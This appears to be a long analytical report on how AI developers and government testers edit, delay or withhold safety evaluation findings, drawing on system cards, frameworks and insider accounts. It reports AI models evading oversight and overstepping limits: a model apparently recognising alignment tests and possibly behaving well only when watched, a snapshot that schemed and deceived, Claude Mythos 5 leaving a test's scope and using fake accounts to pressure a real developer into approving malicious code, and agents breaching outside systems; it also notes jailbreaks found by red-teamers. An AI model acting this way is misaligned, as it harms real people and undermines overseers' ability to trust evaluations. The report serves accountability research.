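The Chinese developer Zhipu AI told the Institute that in some cases it had committed in advance to printing an evaluator's independent report in its model card without redactions. That is a stronger promise than OpenAI's, but Zhipu declined to name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether it kept the promise. Elon Musk's company xAI replied that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question.

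A summary can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI's advice on third-party evaluations includes an example, although OpenAI doesn't use it to make this point. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when led to understand that a high score might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still scored 100 percent on both versions of one test. But in 52 percent of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples.

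OpenAI reported both the perfect score and the 52 percent result, and explained why the second calls for caution. If it had reported only the perfect score, readers would have concluded that the model does not sandbag, when it may have behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. When an evaluator also publishes its own report, readers can check whether the company's summary left out a result like this. They can't check that from a quotation, because the company chose which passage to quote.

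The best-known unfavourable finding in a company's own system card appears in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Apollo tested an early snapshot, a version saved partway through development, and found that it schemed and deceived at such high rates that Apollo advised against releasing it inside or outside the company. Anthropic included this advice in the card and said it had since found and largely fixed a fault behind much of the behaviour. It released a later version of the model.

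Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the advice, because it could have described only the finished model and hardly anyone outside the two organisations would have known that the snapshot existed. But publishing the warning also carried fairly little risk. It concerned a version that customers would never use, and the card placed it next to the company's account of the repair. Anthropic would have had much more to lose by publishing advice against releasing the model it was about to sell. The case shows that a company will sometimes publish a harsh finding about a problem it believes it has solved.

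### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental, though the public was already using the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

Both companies classified their models in a way that avoided a report at launch. Exemptions make some sense, since a full report on every minor update would take staff away from more dangerous models. But each company decides for itself whether an exemption applies. OpenAI's current framework, issued the day after it released GPT-4.1, commits it to publishing results for "major deployments". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides. Without a report, outsiders have little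 evidence to dispute that decision.

The written rules were tighter in 2026, partly because some of this reporting had become a legal duty. OpenAI's May framework ties publication to the launch. For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI also promises to update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Every six months, it will check whether the most capable of these models need an update. It will skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception could apply often at a company that releases models frequently. The next model would have its own report, but people still using the old one would rely on an outdated assessment.

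Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, separately from its model releases. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model it uses only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The 30 days start at that determination, not at first use, so a slow assessment gives the company more time.

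A card published at launch is too late to affect decisions about training or internal use. OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run by August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. It was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice. If it does, OpenAI may finish the most important safety document months before the public hears of the model, and who may read that document will matter more than who may read the card.

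### Changes after publication

Companies now keep fairly good records of changes to their frameworks. Anthropic logs each new version of its policy and, in most recent cases, publishes a redline, a copy with every change marked. The exception in the May 2026 log was the February rewrite, the largest change. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, and Anthropic instead published its reasons for the rewrite. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its May 2026 framework, with its justification for them, within 30 days.

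None of these policies contains a similar promise for system cards. A company may log changes to a card anyway, but readers can't count on it. Suppose the company's card in the invented case first describes the model as "probably above" the 30 percent threshold, and a month later someone changes this to "close to". New evidence might justify the change, but without a log, a customer who reads only the later version would not know that the wording had changed.

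### What outside scores measure

Several groups have tried to grade companies' safety documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, it gives a quotation and the reasoning. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

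These are low marks, but the standard was demanding. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score only 54 percent. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined score was 75 percent. Most companies scored nothing for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 scored nothing for internal audit. Some commitments had also become weaker over time, and without change logs outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or just lowered the company's standards.

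The ratings cover only what companies promise to do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They are also out of date for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026, and for OpenAI, which has since added its second framework.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models. The December 2025 edition had 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, but the indicators and the set of companies had changed, so the fall doesn't measure a decline in openness alone. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney both scored 14.

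Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI's disclosures about its o3 and o4-mini models. For each indicator, it gives the company's disclosure, the reason for the score and an example of an answer that would earn the point. OpenAI earned only one point on the first 28 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and environmental impact. It earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. A figure for training compute rounded to one significant digit would have earned another.

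OpenAI's score on these indicators is poor evidence that it hides safety findings. Many of the indicators concern facts that companies treat as trade secrets, and a company could publish every dangerous test result and still score one out of 28. For a few indicators, a company can also earn credit by honestly explaining a gap in what it discloses. For example, it can earn the point on payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. A materiality statement works on the same principle.

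Of these efforts, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most closely related to the editing of findings. It sets out a standard, developed with advice from 23 experts, for reports on whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 questions in six groups, and some of the questions are alternatives for different kinds of test. A grader checks, for example, whether a report states the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, how many times the evaluators ran the test and how uncertain the score is.

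Companies can change a test without readers noticing. When OpenAI evaluated o3, it turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into one with open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can interpret the score only if the company documents what it did. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, they recommend that the company give it to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

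Some of the standard's questions would make slanted editing harder. A company has to disclose what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether it recorded this in advance. It also has to report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what they mean. If a company's testers thought the model was probably above the threshold and an executive disagreed, a report that met the standard would include the dispute.

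But a grader who has only the published report can't know about a disagreement that the company left out. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or conclusions. The invented company's report could get a high score for fully describing its 50 tasks, its scoring method and its confidence interval of 28 to 54 percent, even if it concluded that the results were "statistically consistent with a capability below the threshold" when the company's own testers had written "probably above".

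## Who controls the findings of government testing bodies

Government bodies that test AI models independently may notice when a company's report omits a result. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, both test advanced models. They are publicly funded, so they don't need fees from AI companies, but they rely on those companies for access to models before release. They also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons for withholding a finding.

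### Access by agreement

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but testing one before release depends on the company's cooperation, including which version it chooses to supply. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, the AI Security Institute asks for a version that will help with harmful requests and for the ability to switch safeguards off. In the invented case of the network-intrusion tests, a government tester given only the version with its safeguards on would report 12 percent instead of 40.

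The institute's quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and its most thorough tests take several weeks. A company that hands over a model ten days before launch has in effect ruled out the thorough tests.

Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews by the US government, according to The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). It is unclear whether those agreements let a company read a report before publication or cut anything from it. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's AI security framework.

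### What companies can do to the UK institute's reports

The institute's account of its first year does not mention any right for companies to edit or approve its reports. This is weak evidence that companies have no such right, because the institute wrote the account to start a discussion about testing methods and did not describe its agreements with companies.

The account describes a practice that would make editing harder, which researchers call preregistration. Before the institute starts work on a model, its staff write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report, including the kinds of claims and headline statements they expect to make. In the invented case, the institute could decide in advance that a score of 40 percent would be reported as "probably above the threshold". A company or minister who preferred "statistically consistent with a capability below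 the threshold" would then have to change a sentence that the institute had approved before anyone knew the result.

Preregistration leaves some room for changes, because testers choose the final prompts and settings only once they have the model. Outsiders also can't compare the early draft with the final report unless the institute releases both.

The institute aims to give companies its results before release, so that they can improve their safeguards. But it also wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests, and it tries to share enough about its methods for companies to trust the results, without disclosing the methods in full. When it wrote the account, it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings related to national security. A company that disputes a government result may therefore be unable to check it fully, which is roughly the reverse of METR's position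 at Anthropic.

When the institute published its first results in May 2024, it did not name the four models it reported on, using phrases such as "several LLMs" (large language models) instead (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024). The results showed that all the tested models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but a customer choosing between two of the models could not tell which was worse. Leaving out the names gave companies less reason to object, but it also made the findings much less useful.

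In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, this time naming the models. They tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards, so the findings could inform the companies' decisions to release the models but not the public's first decisions to use them.

The best evidence that the UK institute can publish an unwelcome finding comes from August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's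 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August that named the model. The incident was also awkward for the institute, which had deliberately left internet access on and no longer does so by default.

In October, Anthropic and the institute each published a further investigation. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, XenoSpectrum reports, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Readers can see this disagreement because the two published separately; a joint report might have used compromise wording that hid it. It is still unclear whether Anthropic commented on the institute's drafts or could have asked for cuts.

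### When a government withholds findings

British ministers disclose less about tests the institute has not published. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

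Asked whether the institute had assessed xAI's model Grok before launch, Narayan again declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security reasons. He added that the institute regularly tests models from leading companies and works with them to improve safeguards when it finds weaknesses (Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026)). Parallel Parliament records that he used the same phrase in March when asked what information his department held on the institute's assessment of Grok.

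Readers learn less from these answers than from a marked redaction, which shows that a finding exists. The member who asked about Grok could not tell whether the institute had found something alarming, found nothing, or never received the model.

Ministers have a case for refusing every such question. If they confirmed some tests and declined to discuss others, people would read meaning into each refusal, and a company might be reluctant to share a model whose existence was still secret. The secrecy concern did not apply to Grok, which was already on the market. Because companies can announce tests themselves, the public is more likely to hear about the tests that companies want to mention.

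Ministers also have some power over what the institute tests. In a 2025 letter published by the UK Parliament, a minister told the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks and to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from". An elected government can reasonably set such priorities, but the same power would let a minister avoid an unwelcome finding, without anyone editing a report, by leaving its subject out of the institute's work.

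### The American study that never appeared

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days red teaming AI products, which means testing them by playing the part of attackers, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The targets included Meta's Llama model, the avatar generator Synthesia and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, relaying a WIRED report, describes the exercise as part of a NIST programme called ARIA, run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence.

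The researchers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For example, they could get Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They also tried NIST's own framework for classifying AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

NIST never published the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that it had been "very difficult" to publish such studies even under President Biden. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

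The explanation rests on anonymous accounts, but there is good independent evidence that the exercise took place. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe it on behalf of its organisers in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They confirm that four companies submitted products and call the results "scientifically significant", but don't give them in detail. They call the agency behind the exercise an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they name NIST as a partner in a related exercise held just before it.

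NIST did publish a report on that related work in November 2025, about a year after the testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, NIST, 2025) describes a pilot that covered seven applications from five organisations, with scenarios involving television spoilers, meal planning and travel. NIST was therefore willing to publish some red-teaming results under the new administration, though the milder subject matter may have helped. A year's delay may also be normal for the agency, but that would not explain why the conference report, which was reportedly complete, had still not appeared.

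If WIRED's sources are right, officials held the report back because they expected trouble, without needing an order from the new administration. METR similarly left unflattering claims out of its four-company report before any company objected. The government also had an interest in the report's contents, because the report criticised the government's framework.

Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four companies probably learned about many of the weaknesses in their products. Their customers did not, and neither did other developers whose models might have the same faults. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the kind of red teaming that the unpublished report describes.

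### Mythos 5.1 and the test that didn't happen

A company can also avoid an unwelcome government finding by not submitting the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did get access.

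Anthropic wrote at the time that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026)). The statement doesn't explain why a British government tester was not among those organisations. The UK's Cabinet Office replied that the AI Security Institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

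Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this was the policy for "every new frontier model" (The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026)). Anthropic declined to comment. It had good reason to be careful, because earlier in the year the US government had temporarily stopped it from giving its latest models to foreigners.

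The policy does not fully explain the decision about Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether the White House made its request before 1 September. In the first week of September, the UK institute tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Either the policy did not yet apply to every new frontier model, or the two companies interpreted it differently.

Pressure from Washington is the better-supported explanation for the refusal, although the timing, four weeks after the institute's report on Mythos 5, could also suggest that Anthropic was avoiding another bad result. Anthropic did cooperate with the institute on the October reports. Because of the refusal, the institute, which had documented the older model's misbehaviour, could not check before release whether the new model had improved.

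In October the US government changed its position and let American developers give Britain early access again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but was more guarded about how long the arrangement would last, given that Britain relied on another country's technology. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August he had defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law to require it.

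### What each audience can check

Private reporting lets a tester tell a company exactly how a safeguard failed without telling attackers, and warn a minister months before a public report would be ready. The table compares what three audiences can do with a finding from the UK institute.

| Audience | What it receives | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Results before release, and weaknesses to fix | Whether it can reproduce a failure on its own model | The parts of the test that the institute keeps secret |
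| Ministers | Evidence to inform government decisions | The reasoning, by questioning the institute's staff | Whether the company supplied the right version of the model |
| Parliament and the public | Published reports | The methods and figures in those reports | Whether there are other findings |

Suppose the institute measured the invented model's 40 percent and reported it privately to the company and a minister. The company then published a system card with only the 12 percent it measured with safeguards on. The minister would know that the card left out the more worrying result and could ask the institute to run the test again. A member of Parliament would see only the card. If the member asked about the institute's own test, the "running commentary" rule would prevent the minister from confirming that it took place. Private reporting would leave the government better informed than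 the public and the company's account unchallenged.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. The guidance advises evaluators to keep full logs, to record the model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and to report how uncertain each result is. If a model's written reasoning shows that it suspects it is being tested, evaluators should report that alongside the score. These records would let a later reviewer see that a summary had left out a figure or a qualifier such as "probably". But the guidance does not cover who may publish an evaluation, whether the company may review it first, or who has a right to see the logs.

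## Accounts from current and former employees

Employees are often the only people who have seen both the testers' draft of a report and the published version. They could therefore provide the most direct evidence of editing, but few have described any. Most AI company employees who have spoken publicly complained of hurried tests, restrictive contracts or a careless culture. The most detailed accounts of a company changing its researchers' text come from Google in 2020 and Meta in 2025.

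### Google's review of sensitive topics

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks of scientists' papers. Google told researchers on internal web pages to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Three employees said the policy had begun that June.

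Managers also intervened when papers were nearly finished. One paper was about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but not to hide from the real challenges. A researcher later told the reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products. The table shows the changes Reuters described in this paper and two others.

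| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Concerns about disinformation, discrimination, too little variety and political polarisation | The systems can promote accurate information, fairness and variety | A draft that Reuters read |
| Language models that reproduce private or copyrighted text | Such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | No mention of the legal risks | One person familiar with the matter |
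| Understanding foreign languages | Google Translate was making mistakes | The authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, corrected inaccurate translations | One source |

The change to the first paper is the closest real parallel to the rewording in the invented case of the network-intrusion tests. The draft described what could go wrong with recommendation systems, but the published version described what they could do well instead. Reuters had the manager's request and both versions of the text, which is much better evidence than most insiders can offer. The authors may still have chosen the new wording themselves to satisfy the manager. The evidence for each of the other two changes is a single anonymous source, and the second paper's main technical result, that models can leak text from their training data, survived the review.

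Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist there, said on the record that stopping researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to quality would be a serious censorship problem. She led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who had left earlier that month after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

Gebru said Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and had fired her after she objected. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that she had resigned and that the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication, partly because it ignored work on reducing the harms it described. Their accounts differ on Google's motives, but in both the company refused to approve a paper about the risks of the kind of technology it was developing. The paper was still published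 in 2021. By then Gebru no longer worked for Google, and one of her co-authors, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, had never needed the company's permission.

These events took place before companies routinely published system cards for large models, so they are poor evidence of how Google DeepMind writes its model cards now. They do show that a company can affect a paper's conclusions by asking for a change of tone, without disputing the data.

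### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's research on children who used its virtual reality headsets. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given internal documents to Congress. According to The Washington Post, the group alleged that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research on safety in virtual reality.

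Sattizahn's most specific account concerns an interview at a family's home in Germany. A mother told the researchers that she didn't allow her sons to interact with strangers on the headsets. Her teenage son then said that adults had repeatedly propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the team to delete the recording of the teenager's statement and the written notes. Meta's internal report on the research said that German parents and teenagers feared grooming by strangers, but it left out the teenager's statement that adults had already approached his brother.

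The report could be accurate about the families' fears and still mislead an executive, because families may fear something that has never happened to them, but the boy had described actual incidents. If Sattizahn is right, the deletion also removed the record someone would need to discover the omission.

Meta answered that privacy rules require companies to delete information they have collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Those rules could explain why some recordings were deleted, but they are a less convincing reason for leaving the incident out of the report, because the boy who described it was a teenager and the report could have included his account without identifying the family. Meta also said that the group had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. The company said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual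 reality division since the start of 2022, including studies of youth safety, but that number does not show whether lawyers changed any of them.

The documents also described guidance the company issued in late 2021, weeks after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on harm to teenagers. According to the guidance, researchers could reduce the risks of sensitive work by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications from disclosure in court. They could also write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" or "not compliant".

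The second suggestion is reasonable, since a psychologist may not know whether something is illegal. But together, the two suggestions let a company control how a finding is worded and who can obtain it. The guidance supports the general allegation that Meta managed how researchers wrote about harm. Sattizahn's claim about the order to delete the interview still depends largely on the researchers' word, and Meta disputes what it implies.

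### What OpenAI's researchers could publish

Several former OpenAI employees have described restrictions on publishing research, though none has made a public allegation about a safety evaluation as specific as Sattizahn's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The company did not respond to Fortune about his claims.

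Kokotajlo claimed that lobbyists influenced publication at the company. He had worked there and could have seen such restrictions himself, but he did not name a paper that anyone had changed or blocked, so his claim remains uncorroborated.

Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, made a milder complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote that the constraints on publishing had become too much for him, partly because OpenAI was so prominent and so many people there reviewed its work from different angles. He considered some constraints reasonable, though, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. His willingness to defend part of the policy makes his complaint more credible, but the complaint was about the process, and he did not accuse anyone of falsifying a result.

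According to Windows Central, people close to OpenAI anonymously told WIRED in 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects and preferred reports with positive findings. Tom Cunningham, a former OpenAI economist now at METR, wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

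WIRED also described a reply that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff. Kwon argued that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was building the technology as well as studying it and had to take responsibility for solutions. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

Cunningham's message and Kwon's reply are good evidence of a disagreement within OpenAI, but they include no example of a finding that the company altered. The anonymous allegation is that OpenAI left out whole studies, which can skew the public picture in the same way as leaving unflattering claims out of a single report. The allegation remains uncorroborated, and research on jobs may go through a different review from research on dangerous capabilities.

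### David Robinson and the launch reports

David Robinson was better placed than any of these researchers to know about edits to OpenAI's system cards. He led transparency work on the company's safety team, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. He left in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote in an Atlantic essay on 3 October that OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

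In his essay, Robinson argued that the way OpenAI manages risk guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. The company releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. His example was OpenAI's failure to prevent its AI agents from going rogue during testing, including the breach of Hugging Face's systems. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. News accounts of the essay don't mention any allegation that anyone altered a finding.

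*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson describing his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but whose company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving the live monitoring of its models, and making sure that they did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It did not address how staff write or approve safety reports, but Robinson had not accused the company of distorting them.

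Robinson also gave an interview to Business Insider. 新浪网's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026) summarizes the interview and reports that he felt torn because OpenAI kept publishing warnings about its models and then trained and deployed the same models. The warnings reached the public but, in his view, did too little to change what the company did, which is almost the opposite of a complaint about suppressed findings.

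Robinson also compared the period before a launch to a ballet, with every department's work coming together at once and a great deal of adrenaline. That work includes launch reports. If testers deliver a result two days before publication, whoever writes the report has little time to ask whether the token budget was too small or a caveat is missing. A rushed report could leave out the same qualification that a nervous executive would have cut. Robinson did not report a case of this, so it is only a plausible effect of the pace he described.

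His silence about edited findings is modest evidence against frequent, blatant changes, since he was willing to embarrass OpenAI and had led the work most relevant to the question. The evidence is only modest because calling the launch reports misleading would also have implicated his own work, and confidentiality could have kept him from discussing drafts. His silence is very weak evidence against smaller changes of emphasis, which he may have regarded as ordinary editing.

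At least one unwelcome result reached OpenAI's decision makers. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, the company shelved its Astra launch because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, according to Constantin.

### What OpenAI's board was told

Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board until November 2023, alleged in a 2024 podcast that Sam Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not know how well those processes worked. Toner received this information herself and could compare it with what she learned later, but she was not describing changes to a written evaluation.

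Bret Taylor, who became chair after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, answered by citing an outside law firm's review. The review concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, or the pace of development. That finding is about why the directors removed Altman, not whether he had described safety processes to them accurately.

The full basis for the review's conclusion is unavailable because there was no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article. OpenAI published a short account of the outcome in March 2024. When an investigator gives a company findings only in conversation, there is no document to redact or to compare later with the public account.

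### Claims of hurried tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish the model's safety tests within a week. An anonymous employee told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process," according to techyes.

This claim has better support than most anonymous complaints because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, acknowledged to the Post that the schedule had been tight and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners on safety. The dispute is over whether the pressure made the tests worse.

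The public could not check the test results for signs of haste at the time because OpenAI did not publish the system card until August. Even then, the card could not have settled the dispute, because an honest, accurately worded result from a one-week test can still miss a capability that testers would have found in the third week.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported similar complaints from people who had tested OpenAI's models. They said they used to get months for testing and now sometimes got only days. One recalled that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on repetitive tests, but it helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for.

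Lack of computing power can restrict research, as lack of time can. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he wrote in his resignation statement that safety culture had lost out to products. He was describing what his team could study and did not allege that anyone had rewritten its conclusions.

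### Silence agreements and dismissals

Some departing employees had a financial reason not to give details. In May 2024 Vox reported, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said he had expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

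Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. The company then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms and removed them from its standard exit papers. There is no corroboration that OpenAI ever used the clause to suppress a particular safety finding, but such a clause can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it.

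In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and pointed to changes it had already made to its exit papers. The complaint did not describe an altered report, but if it was accurate, the agreements could have prevented an employee from telling a regulator about one.

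Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind had published an open letter the month before, saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about the risks of AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but signatories bound by the agreements they described could not easily have given those details.

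A newer dispute concerns employees' freedom to talk to external evaluators. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, both inside the company and with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

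The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. All three denied leaking to the press. Korbak said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that senior staff had supported his work with outsiders. Wang had asked the IT department to remove her access to an executive's inbox. She opened a sensitive email there and said she reported the mistake within minutes.

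Outsiders can't check most of this because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three have an obvious interest in clearing their names. Their account of the effect on colleagues is also their own impression. But employees could become more cautious without knowing who was right. A researcher who isn't sure whether a conversation with METR is permitted may answer only the question METR asked.

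Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or give evaluators much less access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, so the first fear proved wrong. The fear about access looks more reasonable because the agreements fell far short of Altman's pledge, but no public evidence links their limits to the firings.

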